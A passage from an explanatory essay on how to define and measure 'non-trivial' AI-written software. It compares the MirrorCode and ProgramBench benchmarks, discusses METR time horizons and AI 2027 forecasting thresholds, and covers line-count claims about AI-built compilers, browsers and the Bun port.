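| Programs | All 25 | The 15 in Medium and Large |
| Languages per program | Six for Small and Medium | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except on Large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Dropping the small programs lowers a model's score, while a tenfold token budget can only raise it. A model that scored 40 percent on the leaderboard could be much better than one that scored 56 percent in the original results. In the example above, the second model solved 27 percent of the programs the leaderboard includes.

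The leaderboard's conditions are more generous in some ways but stricter on time. One attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Under the leaderboard rules, it would have been stopped after seven days.

These budgets are expensive. One of MirrorCode's developers said in the online discussion that a billion tokens on pkl cost about $550 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, an attempt that used 10 billion tokens would cost $5,500, and the leaderboard's 90 attempts per model could cost up to $495,000. Newer models aren't always cheaper to run. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

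### Why the same model scored 56 percent and zero

When ProgramBench came out, the same MirrorCode developer was surprised that no model had fully rebuilt any of its programs, since Claude Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt almost every MirrorCode program up to the size of gotree. The developer suspected that the tasks were unfair or impossible, or that ProgramBench's researchers were under-eliciting the models, which means testing them in conditions that don't bring out what they can do. This was a first reaction, and the developer planned to study the question later.

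Some people in the discussion agreed that ProgramBench's tasks were impossible, for the reasons its critics gave. Someone else replied that ProgramBench was simply harder. In their view, MirrorCode mostly tests routine programs of moderate length, such as `cal`, which any second-year computer science student should be able to write. Only pkl came close to SQLite or FFmpeg in complexity, and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to rebuild it.

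The developer answered that FFmpeg and SQLite are among the hardest tasks in ProgramBench, and that the models had failed even the easiest ones. The developer also offered to bet that an average student could not pass all 1,365 `cal` tests within three days. The critic thought three days was unreasonable, since students would need time to research and test, but still said that writing the program takes no great expertise.

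The developer's argument is stronger. The difficulty of FFmpeg can't explain why nine models all failed on much smaller programs, including one of 212 lines. The developer had also said that a larger budget might be enough to overcome the failure on pkl, and Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt that program soon afterwards, although the newer model may have mattered more than the budget.

| | MirrorCode, original results | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
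|---|---|---|
| Reference programs | 25 | 200 |
| Program sizes | Small utilities up to programs like pkl (61,000 lines) | 212 to 2.7 million lines, median 8,635 |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens or more, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Implementation language | Assigned | Any |
| Pass rule | Every test | Every test |
| Fully solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

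Only program size and the pass rule are relevant to the threshold for non-trivial software. The two benchmarks use the same pass rule, and their program sizes overlap a great deal. A more lenient pass rule wouldn't have made their results similar. Claude Opus 4.7 passed an average of 51 percent of the tests on ProgramBench, while failed attempts on MirrorCode typically pass at least 90 percent.

Most of the gap must therefore come from the test conditions, including the time limit. The gotree rebuild took 14 hours, so ProgramBench's limit would have ended it less than halfway through. But longer limits alone would probably have changed little in May, because the agents nearly always stopped on their own. Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench, compared with $251 on gotree.

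The visible tests are a likely reason for this difference in persistence. Suppose an agent has written most of a text-processing tool and thinks it has finished. In MirrorCode, it can run the scoring tool, learn that 140 of 900 visible tests fail, and examine each failure. In ProgramBench, it has to come up with new commands, compare the two programs' outputs itself and decide when it has checked enough. If it never tries an empty file, it won't find out that its program crashes on one.

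The visible tests also show the agent which parts of the program matter. If a program has 200 options and the tests cover 60, the MirrorCode agent can concentrate on options like those in the visible tests, while the ProgramBench agent has to treat all 200 as equally important.

The agent software seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues used a deliberately minimal agent program. Epoch AI's is also simple, though it includes the scoring tool and condenses earlier work so that an attempt can continue past the amount of text the model can handle at once.

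The tasks may also differ in fairness. MirrorCode's designers did a lot of manual work to ensure task quality. The developer said that doing this for 200 programs would have taken huge resources. ProgramBench relied on an automated process and an audit.

By November, the best model had fully rebuilt 38 ProgramBench programs under the original limits and without visible tests, so the zeros in May were partly due to the models of the time. The Claude models that did best in November also spent more than ten times as much per task as Claude Opus 4.7 had, which is consistent with the earlier attempts ending too soon. Showing agents two thirds of ProgramBench's tests, with everything else unchanged, would measure how much of the gap is due to the visible tests.

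### Memorised source code

The source code of MirrorCode's reference programs is public, so the models have probably seen it in training. A model that has memorized how gotree stores a tree has a large advantage over an engineer who has never read the code.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. AI systems rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it contributed.

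Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they hadn't detectably memorised and failed on some they had, so detectable memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. This evidence doesn't show how much memorisation helps, because the same pattern would appear even if memorisation raised the chance of a full rebuild from 30 to 60 percent. Well-known programs are also more likely to be memorised and may be larger than average, which could make them harder to rebuild and hide part of the benefit.

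Requiring different languages helps a little against memorization. There is much less public code in Ada than in Go, and an Ada version of gotree can't be a word-for-word copy of the original. But a model could still translate a design it remembers, and ProgramBench's experiment with different languages has the same weakness.

Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private. This stops AI developers from training on the tasks and tests for those programs, but a program's source code may still be in the training data if it was already public.

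How much memorisation matters depends on the claim. Programmers reuse patterns they have seen before, and one participant in the online discussion called recall a legitimate goal for a coding agent. A company that wants another calendar utility has little reason to care whether the model remembers an old one. But a claim that AI can write *new* software needs evidence from programs the model can't remember. Epoch AI expects the abilities to carry over to unseen codebases. The most direct test would use programs whose source code has never been public, such as a company's internal tools, with the owner's permission.

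### What the reference program decides in advance

Epoch AI describes the original program, documentation and tests as a precise specification, so the agent only has to work out how to satisfy it. For most new software, somebody also has to work out what the program should do.

For example, a tree file might contain two species with the same name. A program could reject the file, rename one species or keep both. Each choice affects users, because a biologist may have duplicated a name by mistake or may have two samples from the same species. The original developers had to choose, perhaps after asking biologists. An agent that rebuilds the program only has to run the original on such a file and copy the result.

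Evidence from other tests suggests that these decisions are a weak point for AI systems. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of a change. Cognition built the benchmark and sells a coding agent, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. The benchmark's tasks are changes to existing projects, graded on correctness and design, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent. Other demands of the tasks may also have lowered these scores, so they don't measure how much unclear intentions contributed.

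Like ProgramBench, MirrorCode doesn't grade the structure of the code, so an agent could put all of gotree in one function and get full marks. MirrorCode compares printed output exactly, which limits it to programs that take an input and give the same output every time, such as a tree toolkit or a compression program. It would not work for a drawing program, or for an online shop where two customers may try to buy the last item at the same moment.

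Some real work closely resembles a MirrorCode task. For example, a bank may want to replace a 30-year-old interest calculation program that runs only on obsolete machines with one that gives the same results to the last cent. The old program's behavior defines nearly everything the new one should do, and the bank can use it to generate as many tests as it likes. For that job, the gotree result is strong evidence that an AI system could do most of the programming, although the bank would still want someone to look for rare errors like the one failed test in 2,001.

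## Human working time as the threshold: METR's time horizon and the superhuman coder

Most of the thresholds above count something in the code or its tests, but METR measures a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Two hundred near-identical database tables count for less on this scale than they would by lines of code, because people write them quickly, while a short routine that takes an expert a week counts as a week. "Non-trivial" could then mean taking a person more than a day, or more than a month. The time bands in SWE-bench Verified and the range for gotree are estimates, but METR times people it hires to do most of its tasks.

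### From test results to a number of hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length by timing people who complete it. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

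The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Each AI system attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100 percent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. One way to write it is:

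P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

P is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, makes a convenient example. Its 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. For the curve to pass through both points, (25/137)^k has to equal 1/4, which makes k about 0.81. The rest of the curve follows:

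| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The choice of success rate makes a large difference because the curve is shallow. The success rate reaches 99 percent only for tasks that take people about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But someone who wants the reliability in Marcus's coding criterion would care much more about the high-success end of the curve than about the two-hour figure.

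A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with that last group.

### Long tasks and the 16-hour limit

*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports that the 50 percent time horizon grew from 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later.

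The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models already solve most of the suite. The interval includes 40 hours, so we can't tell from this measurement whether Claude Opus 4.6 met a threshold of one 40-hour week.

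METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that keeping up with the models requires much longer tasks.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

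The growth rate of the time horizon is better established than its length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a LessWrong user, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92.

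The same multiple of human working time can mean different increases in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

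### Whose time counts

A person's speed depends on what they already know. METR's contractors are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. It acknowledges that its times are probably too long for professionals who do similar work every day.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports that when METR gave contractors real issues from its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as people who knew the code. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours could therefore take someone who knows the code between 27 and 96 minutes. A threshold of "one day's work" would include that task if it were based on the newcomer's time and exclude it if it were based on the experienced worker's, although the required code change is the same. The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified imagined a worker between the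 two, an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase.

Familiarity with a codebase matters less on longer projects. If learning the codebase takes two weeks, a one-day job takes a newcomer 11 working days, 11 times as long as it takes an insider. A 26-week job takes the newcomer 28 weeks, only 8 percent longer.

Specialist knowledge can change which of two programs counts as larger. A cryptographer might need one week to write the elliptic-curve routine from earlier, while a good web developer might need 20 weeks, most of them spent studying. If either could build an online shop in ten weeks, the shop is ten times the size of the routine when measured by the cryptographer's time, but half its size when measured by the web developer's.

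METR's task lengths don't fully reflect this expertise, because METR averages only the times of people who succeed. If five developers try the cryptographic routine and only the one who has written such code before succeeds, the task's recorded length is that person's time. The four failures don't increase the recorded length, even though they show that the task requires rare knowledge. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the AI systems' horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent.

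Human motivation also affects the measured horizon. People fail at long tasks too, so an alternative measure defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI system's success rate drops to the human rate. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this measure and gets the horizon in its title, about 840,000 years. But METR's baseliners had fairly weak incentives. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same measure would give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026.

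### A superhuman coder at 1.5 months or ten years

The best-known attempt to set a threshold in human time comes from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. For the forecast behind it, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had to decide what time horizon an AI system would need to be a "superhuman coder".

The definition of a superhuman coder concerns an AI company's own programming work. An AI system qualifies if the company could use 5 percent of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, including tasks in any researcher's area of expertise. These tasks include writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

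Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on a reliability of 80 percent but disagreed widely on the horizon:

| | Central estimate | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |

These are working months and years, with 2,000 hours to a year, so Jurkovic's central estimate of 1.5 months is about 250 hours and Lifland's of 10 years is about 20,000 hours. Lifland's is 80 times as long, or about 6.3 doublings. If the doubling time stayed at Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate of 4.5 months, AI would reach Lifland's threshold about 28 months after Jurkovic's. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap would be about 23 months.

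Lifland reached ten years in two steps. Lifland first estimated a required horizon of six months on real work, measured by how long the best engineers take when given strong incentives, because an AI system that fairly consistently handles tasks of that length should be able to automate large coding projects. Lifland then converted this into a horizon on METR's kind of tasks, which lack some difficulties of real work, especially poor feedback on whether the code is right. The conversion also accounted for METR's baseliners being slower than the best engineers. Together, these corrections multiplied the requirement by 20.

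Jurkovic argues the opposite. METR's baseliners have a horizon of only about 90 minutes when judged the same way as AI systems, so a system that matches this might already outdo people at many coding tasks. Jurkovic thought ten years was a sensible upper bound, and that a system with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues.

Most of the disagreement between the two comes from Lifland's conversion, which accounts for 4.3 of the 6.3 doublings, or about 19 of the 28 months. The other nine months come from their different estimates of how large a project a top engineer handles (six months versus 1.5). Newcomers' slowness can't justify much of the conversion for projects this long, as the 26-week job shows, and Lifland makes the same point about familiarity. Most of the factor of 20 therefore has to come from the belief that METR's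 tasks are easier than real work in other ways.

The 28 months also depend on a constant doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic gave probabilities of 45 and 40 percent to a trend in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Starting from the 15-minute horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at 80 percent reliability in March 2025, the two assumptions give:

| Doubling time | Reaches 1.5 months after | Reaches 10 years after | Gap |
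|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | 28 months |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 29 months | 37 months | 8 months |

This leaves out the forecast's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up AI research. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the total time cannot exceed 45 months, however many doublings the threshold requires. An AI system would pass the thresholds of 1.5 months, ten years and 1,200 years within that time, so the choice between them hardly affects the forecast. The forecast depends mostly on an assumption about tasks far longer than any that METR had tested.

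Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated how many lines of code a task of a given length involves. An eight-hour task in METR's suite involves changing about 250 lines, and the number seemed to grow in proportion to the time. They put a one-month task at about 10,000 changed lines, although a working month is about 20 times as long as eight hours, which gives only 5,000. COCOMO's estimate for 10,000 lines is much higher than one month, at 27 person-months, partly because it includes design and documentation, while METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading. If the number of lines grows strictly in proportion to time, Jurkovic's threshold corresponds to about 8,000 changed lines and Lifland's to about 625,000.

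### How the requirement faded from the forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, later replaced the superhuman coder with an "automated coder". A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. He estimates that the horizon doubles every four months, so this change alone brings his forecast date for the automated coder forward by about six months.

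By August the group had doubts about the whole approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other indicators, revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies), and prefer uplift.

Kokotajlo's figures show why. He estimates an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20, and five months for each doubling of (uplift − 1). That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The group's fuller model requires an uplift of 32 in the median case, which would take 25 months at the same rate. Choosing between these two requirements moves the date by about four months, while choosing between Jurkovic's and Lifland's horizons moves it by 28 months.

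The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" that could replace the best human researchers, and all its authors expect one in 2027. Five simple models extrapolate measures such as the pace of AI progress, uplift, and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. None of them requires AI to reach a particular time horizon. The group's fuller model, in which a time horizon is one of three possible anchors for the automated coder, provides another forecast.

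METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the largest influence on the update. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

These newer indicators may be better for predicting when AI will automate research, but they are little help in deciding what counts as non-trivial software. A company might lay off its engineers because AI writes thousands of small scripts very cheaply, or because it can write a whole compiler. The definition of an automated coder does not distinguish between these cases.

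### Long projects that divide into short tasks

Almost nobody works alone on one coding task for ten years. A 20,000-hour project is more likely to take ten people a year, with each person handling pieces that take days or weeks. If an AI system can complete all the pieces, it might build the whole program without having a ten-year time horizon. If this objection is right, human time is a reasonable measure up to a few weeks, but beyond that it mostly reflects how many pieces a project has.

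METR's definition of a long task excludes work that many people could easily share out. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, the wholesaler's record-keeping software is closer to a short task repeated 200 times than to one long task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

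A better reply is that dividing a project well can be the hardest part of it. Undo in a spreadsheet program, for example, touches almost every other feature. If a manager treats it as a separate two-week job, the mistake may not show until the other parts are finished months later. A team completes such a project in short pieces only because someone keeps the whole design in mind.

Reliability also matters. If a project has 60 one-day pieces that must all work, a system that gets each piece right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, has about a one in 650,000 chance of finishing the project. If the system can recognise a failed piece and make up to four attempts at it, its chance of success rises to 99.84 percent on each piece and 91 percent on the whole project. Real attempts are less independent than this. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon,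 and one such piece would stop the project.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite. At that ratio, a system with a 12-hour horizon on the suite could manage easily checked tasks of about 240 hours, or six working weeks. A long horizon on this kind of work may therefore come largely from the ability to divide a task into pieces, test them and retry the ones that fail. That ability helps much less when a client can't say exactly what the program should do.

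The objection is strongest as a point about measurement. Nobody has timed work that takes ten person-years, so a threshold of that length relies on a forecast. METR could hire a team to do the work, but at $15,000 a month a single attempt would cost about $1.8 million, and a task's length is an average over several attempts. METR would also have to decide whether to count working hours or calendar time. For 10,000 lines of code, COCOMO's estimate of working time is three times its estimate of calendar time. If AI time horizons double every 4.5 months, that difference equals seven months of progress. A threshold of a few days or weeks avoids most of these problems.

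### One horizon for different kinds of work

Human working time reflects both a task's size and the expertise it requires, because both make the task take longer. But the time depends on the worker, and it doesn't show whether size or expertise made the task long. A 40-hour task might take 30 hours of typing and 10 of thought, or 39 hours of study and one hour to write 50 lines of code. A company needs that distinction to know whether AI can take over its payroll system or its cryptography.

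Lifland and Jurkovic ran into this problem in their second forecasting method, which starts with projects that take a person about a month and then adds hurdles for larger codebases, vague instructions without tests, several connected projects, and specialised work. Lifland expected AI to need six months of progress at the 2024 rate to handle the vague instructions, compared with three for much larger codebases. In a later clarification, he put significantly more weight on this method than on extending the time horizon, because it deals with the gaps explicitly.

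A task's length does not measure domain breadth. METR's main suite covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within AI research, a task's length poorly predicts how difficult it is for AI. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful.

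Results from AI companies vary just as much with the task. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its own research work in *Research acceleration*. Agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that take people two to four hours without help, and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

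Critics use the same data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best AI system on 1 September had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Redwood Research finds a much smaller gap, with horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The two comparisons use different success rates, and Naam's 26.7 hours is less certain because it comes from a general capability index instead of a direct measurement. The 80 percent rate also makes the internal figure very sensitive to unclear or impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks of every length can't be done, even a perfect system only just reaches 80 percent.

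Averaging over kinds of work can also make two different systems look alike. One might have a 40-hour horizon for every kind of software, while another has a 400-hour horizon for record-keeping programs and a four-hour horizon for cryptography. On a suite with equal numbers of record-keeping and cryptography tasks, each system would have a horizon of about 40 hours.

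## Claims made by line count: a C compiler, a browser and the share of code written by AI

Some of the best-known claims about AI and software come from developers or companies that have agents build something large, then publish the number of lines. Unlike benchmarks, these projects have no pass rule set in advance, so readers have to work out for themselves what the program can do, what the agents reused, how fast it runs and how much people helped.

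### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a 100,000-line C compiler that 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Rust. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he puts the cost at just under $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks.

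The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors. It also compiles SQLite, FFmpeg and Postgres, and passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites. These results are much better evidence than the line count. A 30,000-line compiler that could build Linux would be at least as impressive as this one, and much more impressive than a 300,000-line compiler that couldn't.

The agents had no internet access, and the compiler depends only on Rust's standard library, so it satisfies most readings of the library exclusion in Marcus's criterion. But it still relies on GCC, a widely used free compiler. Linux on x86 processors starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's code for it was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage instead. The new compiler's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's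 output into a finished executable, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.

Carlini also used GCC during development. When the agents began to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. He therefore wrote a test program that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and further rounds could narrow down which ones. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

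Most of Carlini's effort went into this kind of support, including finding test suites, writing build scripts for open-source projects, and designing new tests when the agents kept making the same mistake. Carlini also set the goal and specified parts of the design, such as an internal representation of the code that allows several rounds of optimisation. Paul Dix described this combination of verification and direction as the condition for AI to produce sophisticated software.

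The compiler's final line count gives little idea of how much work the agents did. They produced 140 million tokens of output, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. If a line of Rust takes about 15 tokens, around 1 percent of the output is in the final code. The rest was reasoning, commands, tests and code that the agents later replaced.

The compiler is also a poor substitute for GCC, because even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all its own off. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke something that already worked. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations but did not fully succeed.

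Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes him as generally impressed. Lattner compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team, and argued that AI automates implementation and makes design and stewardship more important. Writing a compiler requires expertise, but much of it is in textbooks, which models are trained on.

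### Cursor's browser of a million lines, or three million

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, announced a much larger project. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue.

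Two days later, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided no build instructions and no version known to work. The developer concedes that Cursor never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but argues that the screenshots and wording gave that impression.

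Cursor soon added a newer version with build instructions. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes building it successfully on a Mac. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon, and Willison's own site was legible.

*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) summarises an interview in which Lin, the engineer behind the project, explained the errors. Requiring every commit to compile would have held up the other agents, so the system tolerated small errors, which agents usually fixed a few commits later. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At 2,000 commits an hour, the 100 that embedding-shapes checked would cover three minutes of work. The check was a good reason to doubt the announcement, but weak evidence that the browser had never compiled. Lin's explanation doesn't excuse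 Cursor for publishing a broken version without pointing to a working one.

The phrase "from scratch" caused a separate dispute. The browser, called FastRender, used parts of Servo, an existing browser engine, to split up HTML and match style rules to page elements. It used a library called Taffy for two common ways of laying out a page. One agent also added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, rather than wait for the agents that were writing a new one. Lin said that the agents chose nearly all of these components and that the instructions had never limited their choice.

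In an online discussion, Lin suggested that a browser could still be "from scratch" if it used only components that other major browsers also use. That would allow the graphics library Skia and the text library HarfBuzz, but probably not Taffy. The rule is reasonable, since even Chrome's developers don't write everything themselves, but Lin proposed it only after the agents had broken it. Critics also exaggerated when they said that the agents had merely combined Servo with other libraries. The agents had written much of the layout and drawing code, and Willison took the obvious display errors as a sign that the browser was not just a wrapper around an existing engine.

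Reports of the browser's size also differed. Lin put it at over a million lines, Cursor's chief operating officer at 1.3 million, and Willison at about 1.6 million. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, counted 3.16 million lines in the repository's Rust files, including test material, the agents' scratch files and libraries that they had copied in. The project kept growing, which explains some of the difference, but the highest figure overstates how much the agents wrote because it includes other people's code.

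The inflated count also raises estimates of human effort. Software Improvement Group, a firm that rates code quality, estimated the 3.16 million lines at roughly 110 person-years. At the same rate, 1.3 million lines would take about 45. The firm rated the browser at 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5 percent of the systems it has measured. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and thought its design could never support a real browser engine.

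Even the lower line counts may be a sign of poor work. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla software engineer, as saying that Servo and the new browser Ladybird each have about a million lines and do much more than Cursor's browser. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* reports that, on a smaller scale, agents also commonly write two to three times as much code as a task needs.

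The critic embedding-shapes then tried to do better. Using a single agent, they produced a 20,000-line browser in three days that displays HTML and CSS, according to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). It uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw images and text. FastRender had about 80 times as many lines and attempted more, but it was not 80 times as good at displaying a page. At the time of Lin's interview, FastRender's JavaScript engine was unfinished and the agents had switched it off.

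### A second browser, with rules about reuse

A browser from late 2026 avoids several of these problems because its owner set the rules before the work began. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes Claude's seven weeks of work on the browser, called SWB. Claude is not allowed to copy code from other browsers or use a finished engine. It can use general-purpose libraries, for example to decode images, but it must write all browser-specific code itself, including the JavaScript engine. It must also record every library and outside idea it uses.

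Claude can still learn from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Claude writes a small test page, runs it in Chromium and reproduces the behaviour, much as an agent does with a reference program in MirrorCode. All 2,745 elements on the BBC page are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them.

SWB has about 400,000 lines of browser code, 500,000 of tests, 130,000 of tooling, and 60,000 of documentation and specifications. Rašić reports these figures separately rather than only giving the total of about 1.09 million lines. The browser code is large, but it is less than 40 percent of that total.

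Rašić chooses which sites should work and answers every technical question with "do whatever you recommend". The one exception was a management decision. In the first few days, Claude ran many agents in parallel, and they kept editing the same files and spending their time on conflicts, so Rašić told it to work on one feature at a time. This worked better, although Cursor's system ran far more agents in parallel with few conflicts.

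The browser is good enough for Rašić to read websites, but it handles complex web applications poorly and runs only on Linux. Rašić doesn't know the programming language Rust and has never looked at the code. The project is therefore strong evidence that AI can write a usable browser without technical guidance, but we can't tell from it whether another developer could maintain the code.

### Bun, a port that went into production

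The AI-written code with the best evidence of practical use is a translation of Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did the translation, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner.

About 64 instances of Claude ran in parallel for 11 days to rewrite Bun in Rust, and wrote over a million lines at a cost of roughly $165,000. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports Sumner's estimate that a human team would have needed about a year. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, so the new code is nearly twice as long, although the lines may have been counted differently.

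Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks), written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so the agents could run it on the Rust version and see what failed. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, adds that Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and, when something went wrong, changed the process that generated the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

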